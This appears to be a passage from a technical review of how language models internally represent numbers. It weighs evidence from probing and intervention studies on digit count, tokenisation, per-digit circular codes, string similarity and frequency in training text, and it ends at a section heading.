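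A system that reads the leading digits as well as the digit count can come even closer to a logarithm. In *Psychophysics of numerical representation*, Möller and Nürk (2011) argue that seemingly logarithmic representations may consist of several straight segments. For example, a system could give each digit count an equal length of the number line and space the numbers evenly within it. It would put 1 at position 1, 10 at 2, 100 at 3 and 1000 at 4, with 55 halfway between 10 and 100. For numbers spaced evenly on a log scale from 1 to 1000, these positions and the true logarithms have an R² of 0.99, although the system never computes a logarithm.

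### A digit counter on groups around powers of ten

AlquBoj's number groups are especially easy for a digit counter to pass. Each group after the first lies around a power of ten, so some of its members have one digit more than the others. A system that stores only digit count would produce these averages:

| Group | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers | Average digit count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9 | 11 | 1.55 |
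| 81 to 120 | 19 | 21 | 2.525 |
| 981 to 1020 | 19 | 21 | 3.525 |
| 9981 to 10,020 | 19 | 21 | 4.525 |
| 99,981 to 100,020 | 19 | 21 | 5.525 |

The averages are almost exactly one unit apart, so the scaling index β is about 1.01, where 1 is perfectly logarithmic. If each of these five groups had the same number of items, the system's rank correlation with magnitude would be about 0.98, slightly higher than any AlquBoj and colleagues report.

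The same groups contain pairs that would distinguish a digit count from a logarithmic scale. A digit count would place 999 a full unit away from 1000, but 1000 and 9999 at the same point. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 999 and 1000 are only 0.0004 apart, while 1000 and 9999 are almost 1 apart. Averaging each group hides both differences. Plotting the individual numbers just below and above each power of ten would show them without a new experiment.

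A language model could plausibly store a count of the digits in a numeral. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a linear readout recovered a running count of items at every depth tested, in six models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Changing the readable count at the final token of the prompt almost never changed the model's answer, so the model evidently wasn't answering from that copy. Digits in a numeral also differ from items in a list, so the experiment doesn't show that models store a digit count.

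### Digit count, token length and token position

A numeral has the same digit count whichever model reads it, but its token length depends on the model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran ten tokenisers on the digits of pi and found that the highest number of digits per token was about twice the lowest.

LLaMA-2 and Mistral give each digit its own token, so token count rises by one with every digit. Llama-3 fits up to three digits in a token, so 7, 70 and 700 each take one token and 7000 takes two. For numbers spread evenly on a log scale from 1 to a million, Llama-3's token count separates only the lower three decades from the upper three. It explains 1 − (3/6)² = 75 per cent of the variance in the logarithm, while digit count explains 97 per cent. Below 1000, every number takes one token in Llama-3,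 so token count explains none of the variance, while digit count still explains 89 per cent.

Testing single-token numerals therefore removes token length as an explanation. In Cacioli's study of numbers from 1 to 1000, the distances between Llama-3's hidden states followed a logarithmic scale even though 25 of the 26 numerals were single tokens, and controlling for tokenisation changed R² by only 0.006. This is good evidence that token length did not produce the pattern in Llama-3, but it provides little evidence about digit count, which accounts for 86 per cent of the variance in the logarithms of those 26 numbers. Cacioli estimates the contribution of digit count separately and finds it smaller than that of magnitude.

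A numeral's token length also affects the position of its last token. With Mistral's tokenizer, the numeral in "The number 200 is a quantity" ends two tokens later than it would if the number were 2. If the words before the numeral stay the same, the last token's position is a constant plus the token length, and a probe could succeed by reading position alone. Averaging over several sentences doesn't solve this, because a longer numeral shifts the position by the same amount in each.

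AlquBoj's prompts largely avoid the problem, because three random numbers, each written twice, come before the number of interest. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the token lengths of the random numbers and L₄ that of the last. The final equals sign then comes at position

constant + 2·(L₁ + L₂ + L₃) + L₄

If the four lengths are independent and vary equally, the random numbers contribute 3 × 2² = 12 parts of the variance in position and the last number contributes one. Position then explains 1/13 of the variance in L₄, or about 8 per cent. Researchers using ordinary sentences could similarly weaken the link between position and the numeral's length by varying the amount of text before the numeral.

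Position therefore probably doesn't explain the order that AlquBoj's group found among random letter strings, which leaves token length as a good candidate.

### Holding length fixed

Adding leading zeros to write 42 as 000042 and 4200 as 004200 gives both numerals the same number of characters. They also have the same number of tokens under any tokeniser that splits digit strings at fixed intervals, so their last tokens fall at the same position. In an informal blog post, *LLMs Counting Digits, Not Storing a Number Line*, Yadav (2026) reports that such padding lowered R² by at most 0.04. Yadav also reports that erasing the directions that encode digit count from a small model hurt comparisons between numbers of different lengths far more than between numbers of the same length.

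A probe that still works when numerals are padded with leading zeros to six places is not relying only on total length. But it could still use the original digit count, which is six minus the number of leading zeros. Failure on padded numerals is also hard to interpret, because leading zeros often appear in codes and serial numbers, so the model may treat 000042 as a label rather than a quantity.

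Another option is to test only numbers with the same digit count, such as those from 100 to 999. Digit count is then constant, but the first digit divides the range into nine equal parts, so with evenly spread numbers it explains 1 − 1/9² = 98.8 per cent of the variance in n. A high score on three-digit numbers therefore shows that the system does more than count digits, but it could still be reading only the first digit. Comparing numbers that share their length and first digit, such as 510 and 590, would remove this cue too, though the second digit would then explain most of the remaining variance.

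Changing the notation can break the link between length and magnitude. Among decimals below 1, a number with more digits can be smaller, as in 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. A probe that has learned that longer means larger should rank these backwards. Negative exponents would also have provided this kind of test, but *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* lists their absence from its artificial questions as a limitation.

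The probes in that study offer some evidence against a pure length code. The probe trained on decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation. If it had learned only length, and numerals in scientific notation were equally long whatever their size, it should have explained none of the variance in their size. However, the examples include both 5.7 × 10² and 1.241 × 10³, so larger numbers may also have been longer in scientific notation.

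Number words have no digits, so digit count cannot directly explain how a model orders them. *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) applied PCA to the vectors for "hundred", "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" in eight versions of ALBERT, a small model that learns by filling in missing words. In every version, the words lay in order of size along the main direction. For a single version, a random arrangement would put five words in order, in either direction, one time in 60. Ordinary usage might explain the order, because texts often mention neighbouring words such as "million" and "billion" together. With only five words, order is also much easier to establish than spacing.

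### The jump from 99 to 100

The digit count jumps from 2 to 3 between 99 and 100, but the two numbers are almost equal on a logarithmic scale. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for such jumps in six models. One theory predicts that the distance between the hidden states for two numbers depends only on the difference between their logarithms. A rival theory adds 1 to that distance whenever the numbers have different digit counts.

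Cacioli tested numbers from 4 to 20 for a jump at 10, and numbers from 70 to 130 for a jump at 100. As a control, Cacioli also tested for a jump at 150, where the number of digits does not change. The table shows how much adding the jump raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances in four of the models, averaged over the layers chosen for the main analysis.

| Model | Token length rises from 99 to 100? | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 | Gain at 150 |
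|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Yes | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yes | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 |

The jump at 100 is convincing because the gain there was 6 to 19 times as large as at 150. The gains at 10 were much smaller, partly because the logarithm already fitted those distances well. Cacioli reports no effect at the control positions, although the gains at 150 were small but not zero.

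These gains don't measure the size of the jump, because the score uses only the order of the distances. The natural logarithms of 70 and 130 differ by only 0.62, so adding 1 makes every pair that crosses the boundary more distant than every pair that doesn't, and adding 5 would give the same result.

The jump does not require a change in the number of tokens, because it appears in Llama-3, which encodes both 99 and 100 as single tokens. Cacioli attributes the jump to changes in character count and in the form of the word. But Llama-3 receives no characters to count, so it must have learned the difference between two-digit and three-digit numbers from how text uses them. It may have learned their digit counts, but usage could also separate them for other reasons. For example, most ages and percentages are below 100.

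The roundness of 100 may also contribute. In *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, PCA arranged the numerals from 0 to 100 roughly in a horseshoe, with larger numbers closer together and 100 standing out from its neighbours. Roundness alone is unlikely to explain Cacioli's result, which depends on all the tested numbers from 100 to 130. Moving the supposed boundary to 105 or 110 would help check this, because a true digit-count effect should weaken as the boundary moves away from 100.

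A jump in the hidden states is also compatible with a magnitude code. Cacioli found that crossing from one to two digits explained a further 5 to 27 per cent of the variance in distances after accounting for the logarithm, so both may be present. Researchers could isolate the magnitude code by dropping every pair that crosses a boundary and checking whether the logarithm still predicts the remaining distances. Mistral would be a hard test around 100, where the correlation peaked at only 0.32 with the jump and 0.14 without it.

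## Do language models store digits and strings instead of quantities?

The sum of 132, 238, 324 and 139 is 833. When a language model gets a sum like this wrong, its answer is more likely to be 633 or 823 than 834, even though 834 is much closer. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) argue from such errors that models store a number as separate digits rather than as a quantity.

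The digits of a number determine its size, so the dispute is about how a model arranges information that digits and quantities share. A model that stores quantities should have similar hidden states for 799 and 800, while a model that stores digits should place 799 closer to 699, which shares two of its digits, than to 800, which shares none.

### Errors of a whole digit

Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to solve 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1000. Most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o made similar errors on sums of 15 numbers.

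Llama 3 outputs any answer up to 999 as one token, so these errors can't come from writing the digits one at a time. The model probably computes the digits separately at some stage. It could still represent the number's overall size, because a person who adds in columns makes the same errors while knowing roughly how much 833 is.

Levy and Geva also asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong for 6 per cent of pairs that differed in the units, 3 per cent in the tens and 8 per cent in the hundreds. A model that compared noisy magnitudes should do worst on the units, where the numbers are at most 9 apart, and should rarely fail on the hundreds. I expect a stored magnitude to be most useful for this task, so these errors are stronger evidence against one than the errors in addition.

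Probes do show the pattern that these answers lack. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* found that comparisons based on decoded magnitudes fell to chance when the two numbers were within about 15 per cent of each other. The two results come from different prompts and mostly different models, but both could hold in one model if it represents approximate magnitudes but compares digits when it answers.

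### Reading a digit from a circle

Levy and Geva looked for each digit on a circle, where 0 follows 9. In base b, the digit t belongs at the point

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

For each digit of a number, they fitted a circular probe with two sets of weights, one for each coordinate. They took the angle of the predicted point in degrees and multiplied it by b/360, where b is the base. In base 10, the digit 7 belongs at 252 degrees, which is the point (−0.31, −0.95). If the probe predicts (−0.2, −0.9), the angle is 257 degrees and the result is 257 × 10/360 = 7.1, which rounds to 7.

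Levy and Geva fitted the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2000 and tested them on the other 200, counting a number as correct only if every digit was right. Accuracy in base 10, averaged from layer 3 onwards, was 0.91 in Llama 3 8B and 0.92 in Mistral 7B. In most other bases it was no higher than 0.2, so the probes' flexibility can't explain their success in base 10. When they treated each number as a single digit in base 2000, accuracy was below 0.01.

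That failure doesn't rule out the model storing an approximate magnitude. Neighbouring numbers in base 2000 are 0.18 degrees apart, whereas neighbouring digits in base 10 are 36 degrees apart. If a probe's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.2 degrees, it will read a digit correctly 99 per cent of the time but a whole number only 1 per cent of the time. Most of its estimates of the whole number will still be within 40 of the right answer.

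A linear probe also cannot bend a number line into a circle. Even if one entry of the hidden state contained the number exactly, the probe could only map that entry onto a straight line. The line that best fits the full circle runs vertically through its centre, so every point on it is at either 90 or 270 degrees. The probe would therefore predict about 500 for the lower half of the numbers and about 1500 for the upper half, and almost every prediction would be wrong.

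The same argument shows that the digit circles are not a by-product of a number line, since a linear probe cannot map a straight line onto a circle that repeats every ten numbers. But a magnitude probe can use the digit circles. For numbers spread evenly from 0 to 999, a linear probe given only the three circles would have an R² of 0.63. A higher score requires more information, such as a separate code for size or a richer code for each digit.

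### Shifting a digit by five

Reversing both coordinates of a point moves it to the opposite side of the circle, five digits away. Levy and Geva did this at layer 3 of Llama 3 8B, using prompts such as "375 + 0 =". Reversing the tens digit should change the answer to 325, because 7 + 5 is 12, which wraps round to 2. They counted an answer as close if it was within about one step of the intended digit. The last column shows how often a random number from 0 to 999 would be that close.

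| Digit changed | Exact | Close | Close by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | 19% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | 0.3% |

The exact results are far above the 0.1 per cent that a random replacement would achieve, so the circles do affect the answer. The close results are much more impressive for tens and units than for hundreds. However, Levy and Geva had to scale the change by a factor of 19, the largest at which the model still answered with a number. When they instead tried to move the number along a linear direction, the model gave the exact target less than 1 per cent of the time. This comparison favours digits, because an edit that moved 375 to 330 instead of 325 would count as a failure even though the magnitude was almost right. Levy and Geva accept that the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

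Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one example, they replaced the activity of the units group during 347 + 231 = 578 with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773, and the model's answer became 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended sum in 51 per cent of additions for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent.

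Both versions of Llama 3 read and write three-digit numbers as single tokens, so the digit groups can't simply reflect how the tokeniser splits the text. But the main experiments used only sums without carrying, which a model can solve one column at a time without using the size of the numbers.

A digit code can also come from words. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They copied part of the hidden state at layer 18 into an ordinary addition problem, and the model often answered 14, the sum of 6 and 8, and sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of answer, the swap worked in over 60 per cent of cases. If the model stored only an approximate magnitude, it would easily confuse 14 with 13 or 15. Confusing it with 114 suggests that the last two digits have their own code. Levy and Geva's circular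 probes, fitted only on numerals, also worked on number words from "zero" to "fifty", with up to 68.6 per cent accuracy.

### Numbers that look alike

The numerals 100 and 200 differ by one character, while 199 and 200 differ in all three. Edit distance measures this as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. It is 1 for 100 and 200, and 3 for 199 and 200. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, argue that language models mix this kind of distance with a numerical one:

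d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|ln(x + ε) − ln(y + ε)|)

Here ε is 0.0001, which lets the formula handle zero. For other numbers it makes almost no difference, and the distance is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The distance is 0.5 between 100 and 200, but 0.005 between 199 and 200.

Marjieh's group asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They converted both distances into similarities and used them to predict the ratings:

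rating = α + β · (edit similarity) + γ · (log-based similarity)

They also repeated the ratings with each number inside int() or str(), which programmers use to mark a value as an integer or text. The table shows the average R² across the models. The last column is the R² of both measures together minus the R² of the log-based measure alone.

| Prompt | Both | Log-based alone | Edit alone | Added by edit |
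|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| int() | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| str() | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Numerical distance matters more than spelling in all three cases, but spelling still contributes when the prompt marks the values as integers. The ratings also change between int() and str(), which shows that they partly depend on how the model interprets the question. "How similar are the two numbers?" is vague, and a person might reasonably say that 100 and 200 are similar because both are round.

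Edit distance became more important for some models in other number bases. For Llama-3.1-70B, the R² for edit distance rose from 0.11 in base 10 to 0.37 in base 4, while the R² for the log-based measure fell from 0.78 to 0.34. Part of this fall could come from the model misreading the numerals. In base 4, "33" and "100" mean 15 and 16, but a model that reads them as decimal numbers will treat them as far apart, even if it compares only magnitudes.

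Marjieh's group then fitted two linear probes to Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the similarity question, one to predict the log-based distance between the two numbers and the other to predict their edit distance. The log-based probe's output correlated at 0.92 with log-based distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The edit probe's output correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with log-based distance. The hidden state therefore contains information about both. Even a perfect probe's output would correlate somewhat with the other distance, because numbers that are close together often share their first digit. The probes read the model's comparison of a pair, so they don't directly show how it stores either number.

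To see whether spelling affects decisions, the researchers asked models to choose a test tube. In one case, the target concentration was about 785 parts per million and the options were 685 and 791. The table gives the share of wrong choices for three of the models.

| Model | Three-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
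| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

Random guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time, so the small model's errors on five-digit numbers could be mostly guesses. Some of the choices would also be hard for a model with only approximate magnitudes. If the target is 522 and the options are 422 and 598, the wrong answer is 100 away and the right one is 76 away. A useful control would replace 422 with 419, which is about as far from the target but shares no digits with it.

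Edit distance alone explained 36 per cent of the variance in GPT-4o's similarity ratings, yet the model almost never chose the wrong tube. Evidently, a model's similarity ratings can depend on how alike two numerals look even when it doesn't confuse their sizes.

Marjieh and colleagues chose the range from 0 to 999 because, they write, each number in it is a single token in all six models. This is doubtful for Mixtral-8x22B, since Mistral 7B, from the same developer, splits numerals into digits. Where each number is a single token, the numbers don't differ in token length or token position. The model also receives 685 and 785 as unrelated tokens, so it must have learned during training that they share two digits. The numbers still differ in digit count, from one to three, and in how often and in what contexts they appear in text. The control also fails for most numerals in base 4, which have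 four or five digits.

### Waves that repeat every ten numbers

A digit circle for the units is a pair of waves that repeat every ten numbers. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* used a probe built from waves of many lengths to recover exact values. Waves that repeat every ten numbers distinguish 3 from 4 but give the same values for 3, 13 and 103. A wave that takes 2000 numbers to repeat changes slowly enough to indicate rough size. A wave code can therefore contain both digits and approximate magnitude, and finding one doesn't show which of them the model stores.

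Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues compared eight models' input vectors for numbers in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. When they ranked the waves in each model by strength, the top 63 were the same in every model. Other tokens showed no such agreement. Probes fitted to one layer also worked well on most other layers, so the representation seems to change little as the model processes a number. Shared training data could explain much of the agreement between models, because the frequency of numbers in text also has periodic patterns.

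They also tested numbers that take two to six tokens, trying to read every piece of a number from the hidden state at its last token. Llama 3, for example, splits 123456789 into 123, 456 and 789. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, they recovered the second-to-last piece with 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for a piece five tokens back. These results show that the hidden state at the last token contains earlier parts of the number as separate pieces, which a model would still have to combine to represent the size of the whole number.

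*Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives a hint that larger models represent more than separate digits. It reports that probes in eight models could read almost perfectly whether a number is even, and its remainder after division by 5 or 10, all of which depend only on the last digit. The remainder after division by 7 depends on every digit, and probes read it no better than chance in the smaller models. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, they scored 84 per cent after correction for chance.

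### Do the accounts compete?

A hidden state has thousands of entries, so it can contain digits, spelling and approximate size at the same time. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose that models store numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They tested this by replacing the hidden state for a number with a reconstruction and measuring how far the replacement moved the model towards the right answer. The table shows the best result at any layer. A polynomial can follow size but not the rapid changes from one digit to the next.

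| Task | Actual state | Helix | Waves only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 |

The waves matter much more than the polynomial for addition and subtraction, but not for multiplication or division. Comparing the two also understates the role of size, because the wave that repeats every 100 numbers can explain 61 per cent of the variance in numbers from 0 to 99.

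Baeumel and colleagues cite a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Lindsey and colleagues found one pathway that estimates the size of a sum and another that computes its last digit.

To test whether one code reduces to another, researchers need pairs of numbers for which the codes predict different distances. The table assumes circles of equal size for units, tens and hundreds, and treats 12 as 012 when placing it on the circles.

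| Pair | Log-based distance | Distance on digit circles | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 and 348 | 0.003 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 347 and 447 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 347 and 947 | 0.63 | 1.90 | 1 |
| 399 and 400 | 0.003 | 1.07 | 3 |
| 12 and 123 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1 |

If apparent magnitude comes only from digit circles, 347 should be as far from 348 as from 447. Similarly, 12 and 123 should be as far apart as 399 and 400 if apparent string similarity comes only from the digits in each place. If edit distance still had an effect after accounting for the circles, that would show that the model also tracks spelling.

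Cacioli offers a different reply to Levy and Geva and to Marjieh's group, finding that the logarithm of magnitude explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variance in distances between hidden states, while digit count explained 8 to 15 per cent. But digit count is the same for 347 and 947, so testing it isn't a substitute for testing digit values or edit distance.

Another approach is to erase the digits from the hidden states and check whether a probe can still recover the number's size. But a three-digit number is 100 times its first digit plus 10 times its second plus its third, so removing every linear trace of the digits also removes every linear trace of the number. A linear probe would then fail even if the model had a separate number line. Erasing only the circles would be a fairer test, since they account for just part of each digit's value.

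The closest test on 2026 models removed only the digit that the model was about to write. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, on additions and subtractions with answers up to 99. They found 22 directions in the hidden state that control the answer, of which 9 affect the next digit and 13 have no direct effect on it. Using only the 13, they could match a number across different types of problem, picking it out of 20 candidates 75.5 per cent of the time. The rate was 38.3 per cent with random directions that also had no direct effect on the next digit, and chance was 5 per cent.

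The 13 directions also affected what the model wrote later. When the researchers changed the values along them from those for 52 to those for 57, the model still wrote 5 first. But in 77.6 per cent of such swaps, its top choice for the second digit matched the new number. They found the same pattern in Ministral 3 14B.

This shows that the model represents more of the answer than the digit it is about to write, but the extra information could be just the next digit. When Juan's group combined the 9 directions for 52 with the 13 directions for 67, the model wrote 57 in 51.6 per cent of cases, taking the tens digit from 52 and the units digit from 67, as we would expect from a digit code. To test for magnitude, they could check whether 49 is closer to 50 than to 59 along the 13 directions.

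Embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search, seem to reflect the spelling of numbers even more. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that, for Qwen3's embedding model and Google's embeddinggemma-300m, the similarity between number vectors followed edit distance more closely than numerical distance. Developers train these models to compare texts, so the result may not apply to the hidden states of models that generate text.

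## Can the frequency of numbers in text explain the structure?

Small numbers appear in text far more often than large ones. A language model could therefore order numbers by how common they are, without representing how large they are, and a probe would still find something that looks like a number line. Comparing numerals of equal length doesn't rule this out, because 100 and 999 have the same digit count but very different frequencies.

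### When rarity looks like size

Suppose the number of times n appears in text follows a power law:

count(n) = C · n^(−a)

Here C sets the overall level and a sets how quickly the counts fall. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log count(n) = log C − a · log n

If C is a million and a is 2, for example, 10 appears 10,000 times, 100 appears 100 times and 1000 appears once. The base-10 logarithms of these counts are 4, 2 and 0. A linear probe can multiply them by −0.5 and add 3 to get 1, 2 and 3, the logarithms of 10, 100 and 1000.

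RSA can't distinguish the two codes either, because the gap between two log counts is always *a* times the gap between the logarithms of the numbers. For any *a*, a line of log counts would also have a scaling index β of 1, the value for a perfect logarithm.

Real counts follow the power law fairly closely. *The compositional nature of number concepts* (Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2025) counted the number words from 1 to 99 in books in six languages. In English, the exponent *a* was 2.05, and log magnitude explained 82 per cent of the variance in log frequency. A probe that read only log frequency could therefore reach an R² of 0.82 for log magnitude on these numbers.

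### Round numbers and years

The remaining 18 per cent makes a test possible. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) counted 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of texts and speech. Round numbers were much more common than their neighbours. The last column of the table shows the value that a probe using only log frequency would assign to each number, if a were 2 and the probe got 99 right.

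| Number | Occurrences | Apparent size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,216 | 45 |
| 99 | 881 | 99 |
| 100 | 14,819 | 24 |
| 101 | 429 | 142 |
| 999 | 182 | 218 |
| 1000 | 6,975 | 35 |
| 1001 | 54 | 400 |

A probe that tracks magnitude should place 99, 100 and 101 close together, while one that tracks frequency should place 100 far below both neighbours, because round numbers, like small numbers, tend to appear more often in text.

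Years are useful for the same reason. Woodin's group predicted each number's frequency from its size and roundness, and the ten numbers that most exceeded the prediction were 1984 to 1993, the years just before the corpus was completed. A frequency code should make 1990 seem much smaller than 1490. But such exceptions vary by corpus. Numbers around 38,000 were also unusually common in this one because it includes records that cite the page numbers of a news archive. Researchers should therefore count numbers in the training text of the model they are studying.

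If the hidden state contains both a number's log frequency and whether it ends in zero, a probe could still get round numbers right by learning to correct for how much more often they appear in text. Fitting the probe only on numbers that aren't round, then testing it on round ones, would prevent it from learning this correction.

Cacioli's 26 numbers can't provide this test, because every one above 9 is a multiple of 5. Cacioli instead addresses frequency by comparing numbers with equally common nouns.

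### Peaks that frequency produces by itself

The waves that repeat every ten numbers, which many researchers read as a digit code, raise the same problem. In *Convergent Evolution*, Deqing Fu, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly waves of each period appear in models' input vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. These included transformers (the standard language model design) such as Llama 3, models with other designs, and GloVe and FastText, older methods that learn one fixed vector per word from the words around it.

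The raw counts of numbers in the training text had the same peaks. Round numbers probably explain this, since counts that jump at 10, 20 and 30 form a pattern that repeats every ten numbers.

To see whether the peaks meant anything more, Fu's group trained several small models on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then fitted linear probes to predict each number's remainder after division by T. They scored the probes with

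κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The table gives κ as a percentage. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, and residual connections let information bypass a layer.

| System | Odd or even (T = 2) | Last digit (T = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer sequential design | 95 | 78 |
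| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Raw counts | chance | chance |

The plain LSTM had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer, but a probe could not read the last digit from the LSTM's number vectors. Fu's group notes that the LSTM's waves closely resemble those in the raw counts, which suggests that its vectors contain little besides how often each number appears in text.

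The peak and the probe measure different things. Suppose we sort the numbers into ten groups by last digit and average the vectors in each group. The strength of the waves at period 10 and its fractions depends only on how far apart these ten averages are. For a probe to succeed, the vectors within each group must also be close together, at least in some directions.

Fu's group prove that if the strength is zero, all ten averages coincide and a probe fitted by logistic regression, the kind they used, learns nothing. They state this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. For example, if three even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 and three odd numbers at 1, 1 and −2, both groups average 0, but a probe that calls negative positions even and positive ones odd is right four times out of six. The waves are necessary for a probe to classify every number correctly, because that requires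 the averages to differ.

To prove that they aren't sufficient, Fu's group place each number on a single line at

e(n) = A·r + B·m

where r is the last digit and m is the number of tens, so 347 has r = 7 and m = 34. The gaps between the ten averages depend only on A. With A = 5 and B = 0.03, all the numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18 and all those ending in 4 lie between 20 and 23, so a probe can read the last digit perfectly. With A = 5 and B = 50, the position is simply 5n, an ordinary number line. Numbers ending in 3 are now spread along its whole length, and no linear classifier can be right more than 10.9 per cent of the time. The wave at period 10 is equally strong in both cases.

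This shows that a strong wave isn't enough to establish meaningful structure, but it is weaker evidence about peaks. On an ordinary number line, waves with periods close to 10 are about as strong as the wave at 10, so there is no peak. The LSTM and the raw counts are better evidence that a peak can appear without meaningful structure.

### Training on altered text

Fu's group also retrained the transformer on text they had altered or divided to remove particular kinds of information. The table shows how well a probe could then read the last digit.

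| What the model could learn from | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers in view at once | 77.2 |
| Passages of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers in view | 53.0 |
| Passages of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Only 1 number in view | 45.0 |
| Passages of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Each text's numbers replaced with a run of numbers from other texts | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced with a random one, keeping overall frequencies | chance |

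The peaks were nearly the same in all of these models, so they depend only on frequency. Whether a number's last digit can be read depends on the words and other numbers around it.

The final row is the most useful here because numbers in that text differ only in frequency. If a probe found log magnitude in a model trained on it, the probe would have to be detecting frequency. Fu's group probed that model for remainders but not for magnitude, so no one has yet measured how much of a number line comes from frequency alone.

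Other training runs show that a digit code doesn't require the number frequencies of ordinary text. Models trained only to add numbers of up to nine digits had near-perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When the researchers wrote the sums in base 15, the readable remainders were those after division by 3, 5 and 15.

*FoNE*, by Zhou, Fu and colleagues, claims that the vectors for numbers "primarily reflect their frequency in text corpora". Given these results, that seems to describe the LSTM well but the transformer poorly, although κ doesn't show how much of the variation in the vectors comes from frequency.

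### Nine models and four corpora

If frequency shapes the number line, models trained on different text should space numbers differently. *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper by Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, tested this with four training corpora and nine models trained on them. They counted the whole numbers from 0 to 10,000 in each corpus and estimated how steeply the counts fell. They used PCA to place the models' hidden states on a line and calculated β, which is lower when compression is stronger.

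Models had a higher β when their training text contained relatively more large numbers. Models with a higher β were also better at comparing numbers.

Nine models is a small sample for this claim. Even if they were independent, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.93. They aren't independent, because models trained on the same corpus share number frequencies. The four corpora give at most four values to compare with β, and they would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24. The corpora may also differ in how much mathematics or code they contain, and the models may differ in size or tokeniser. Awad and colleagues therefore call their evidence correlational.

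Frequency may also explain the link with accuracy. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, by Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, examined how models' performance on numerical problems varies with the frequency of the terms in their training data. According to Cacioli, frequency strongly predicted accuracy. A model that has seen more large numbers may therefore compare them better even if the spacing of its number line has no effect.

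Awad's result is evidence against the simplest frequency code. If models stored log frequency and the counts followed a power law, β would be 1 for every corpus. If they stored the raw counts, β would be 10^(−a), which rises as the counts become flatter. But with a = 1, β would be 0.1, far below the 0.54 to 1.33 that *Number Representations in LLMs* reported with PCA.

### Why a system might compress common numbers least

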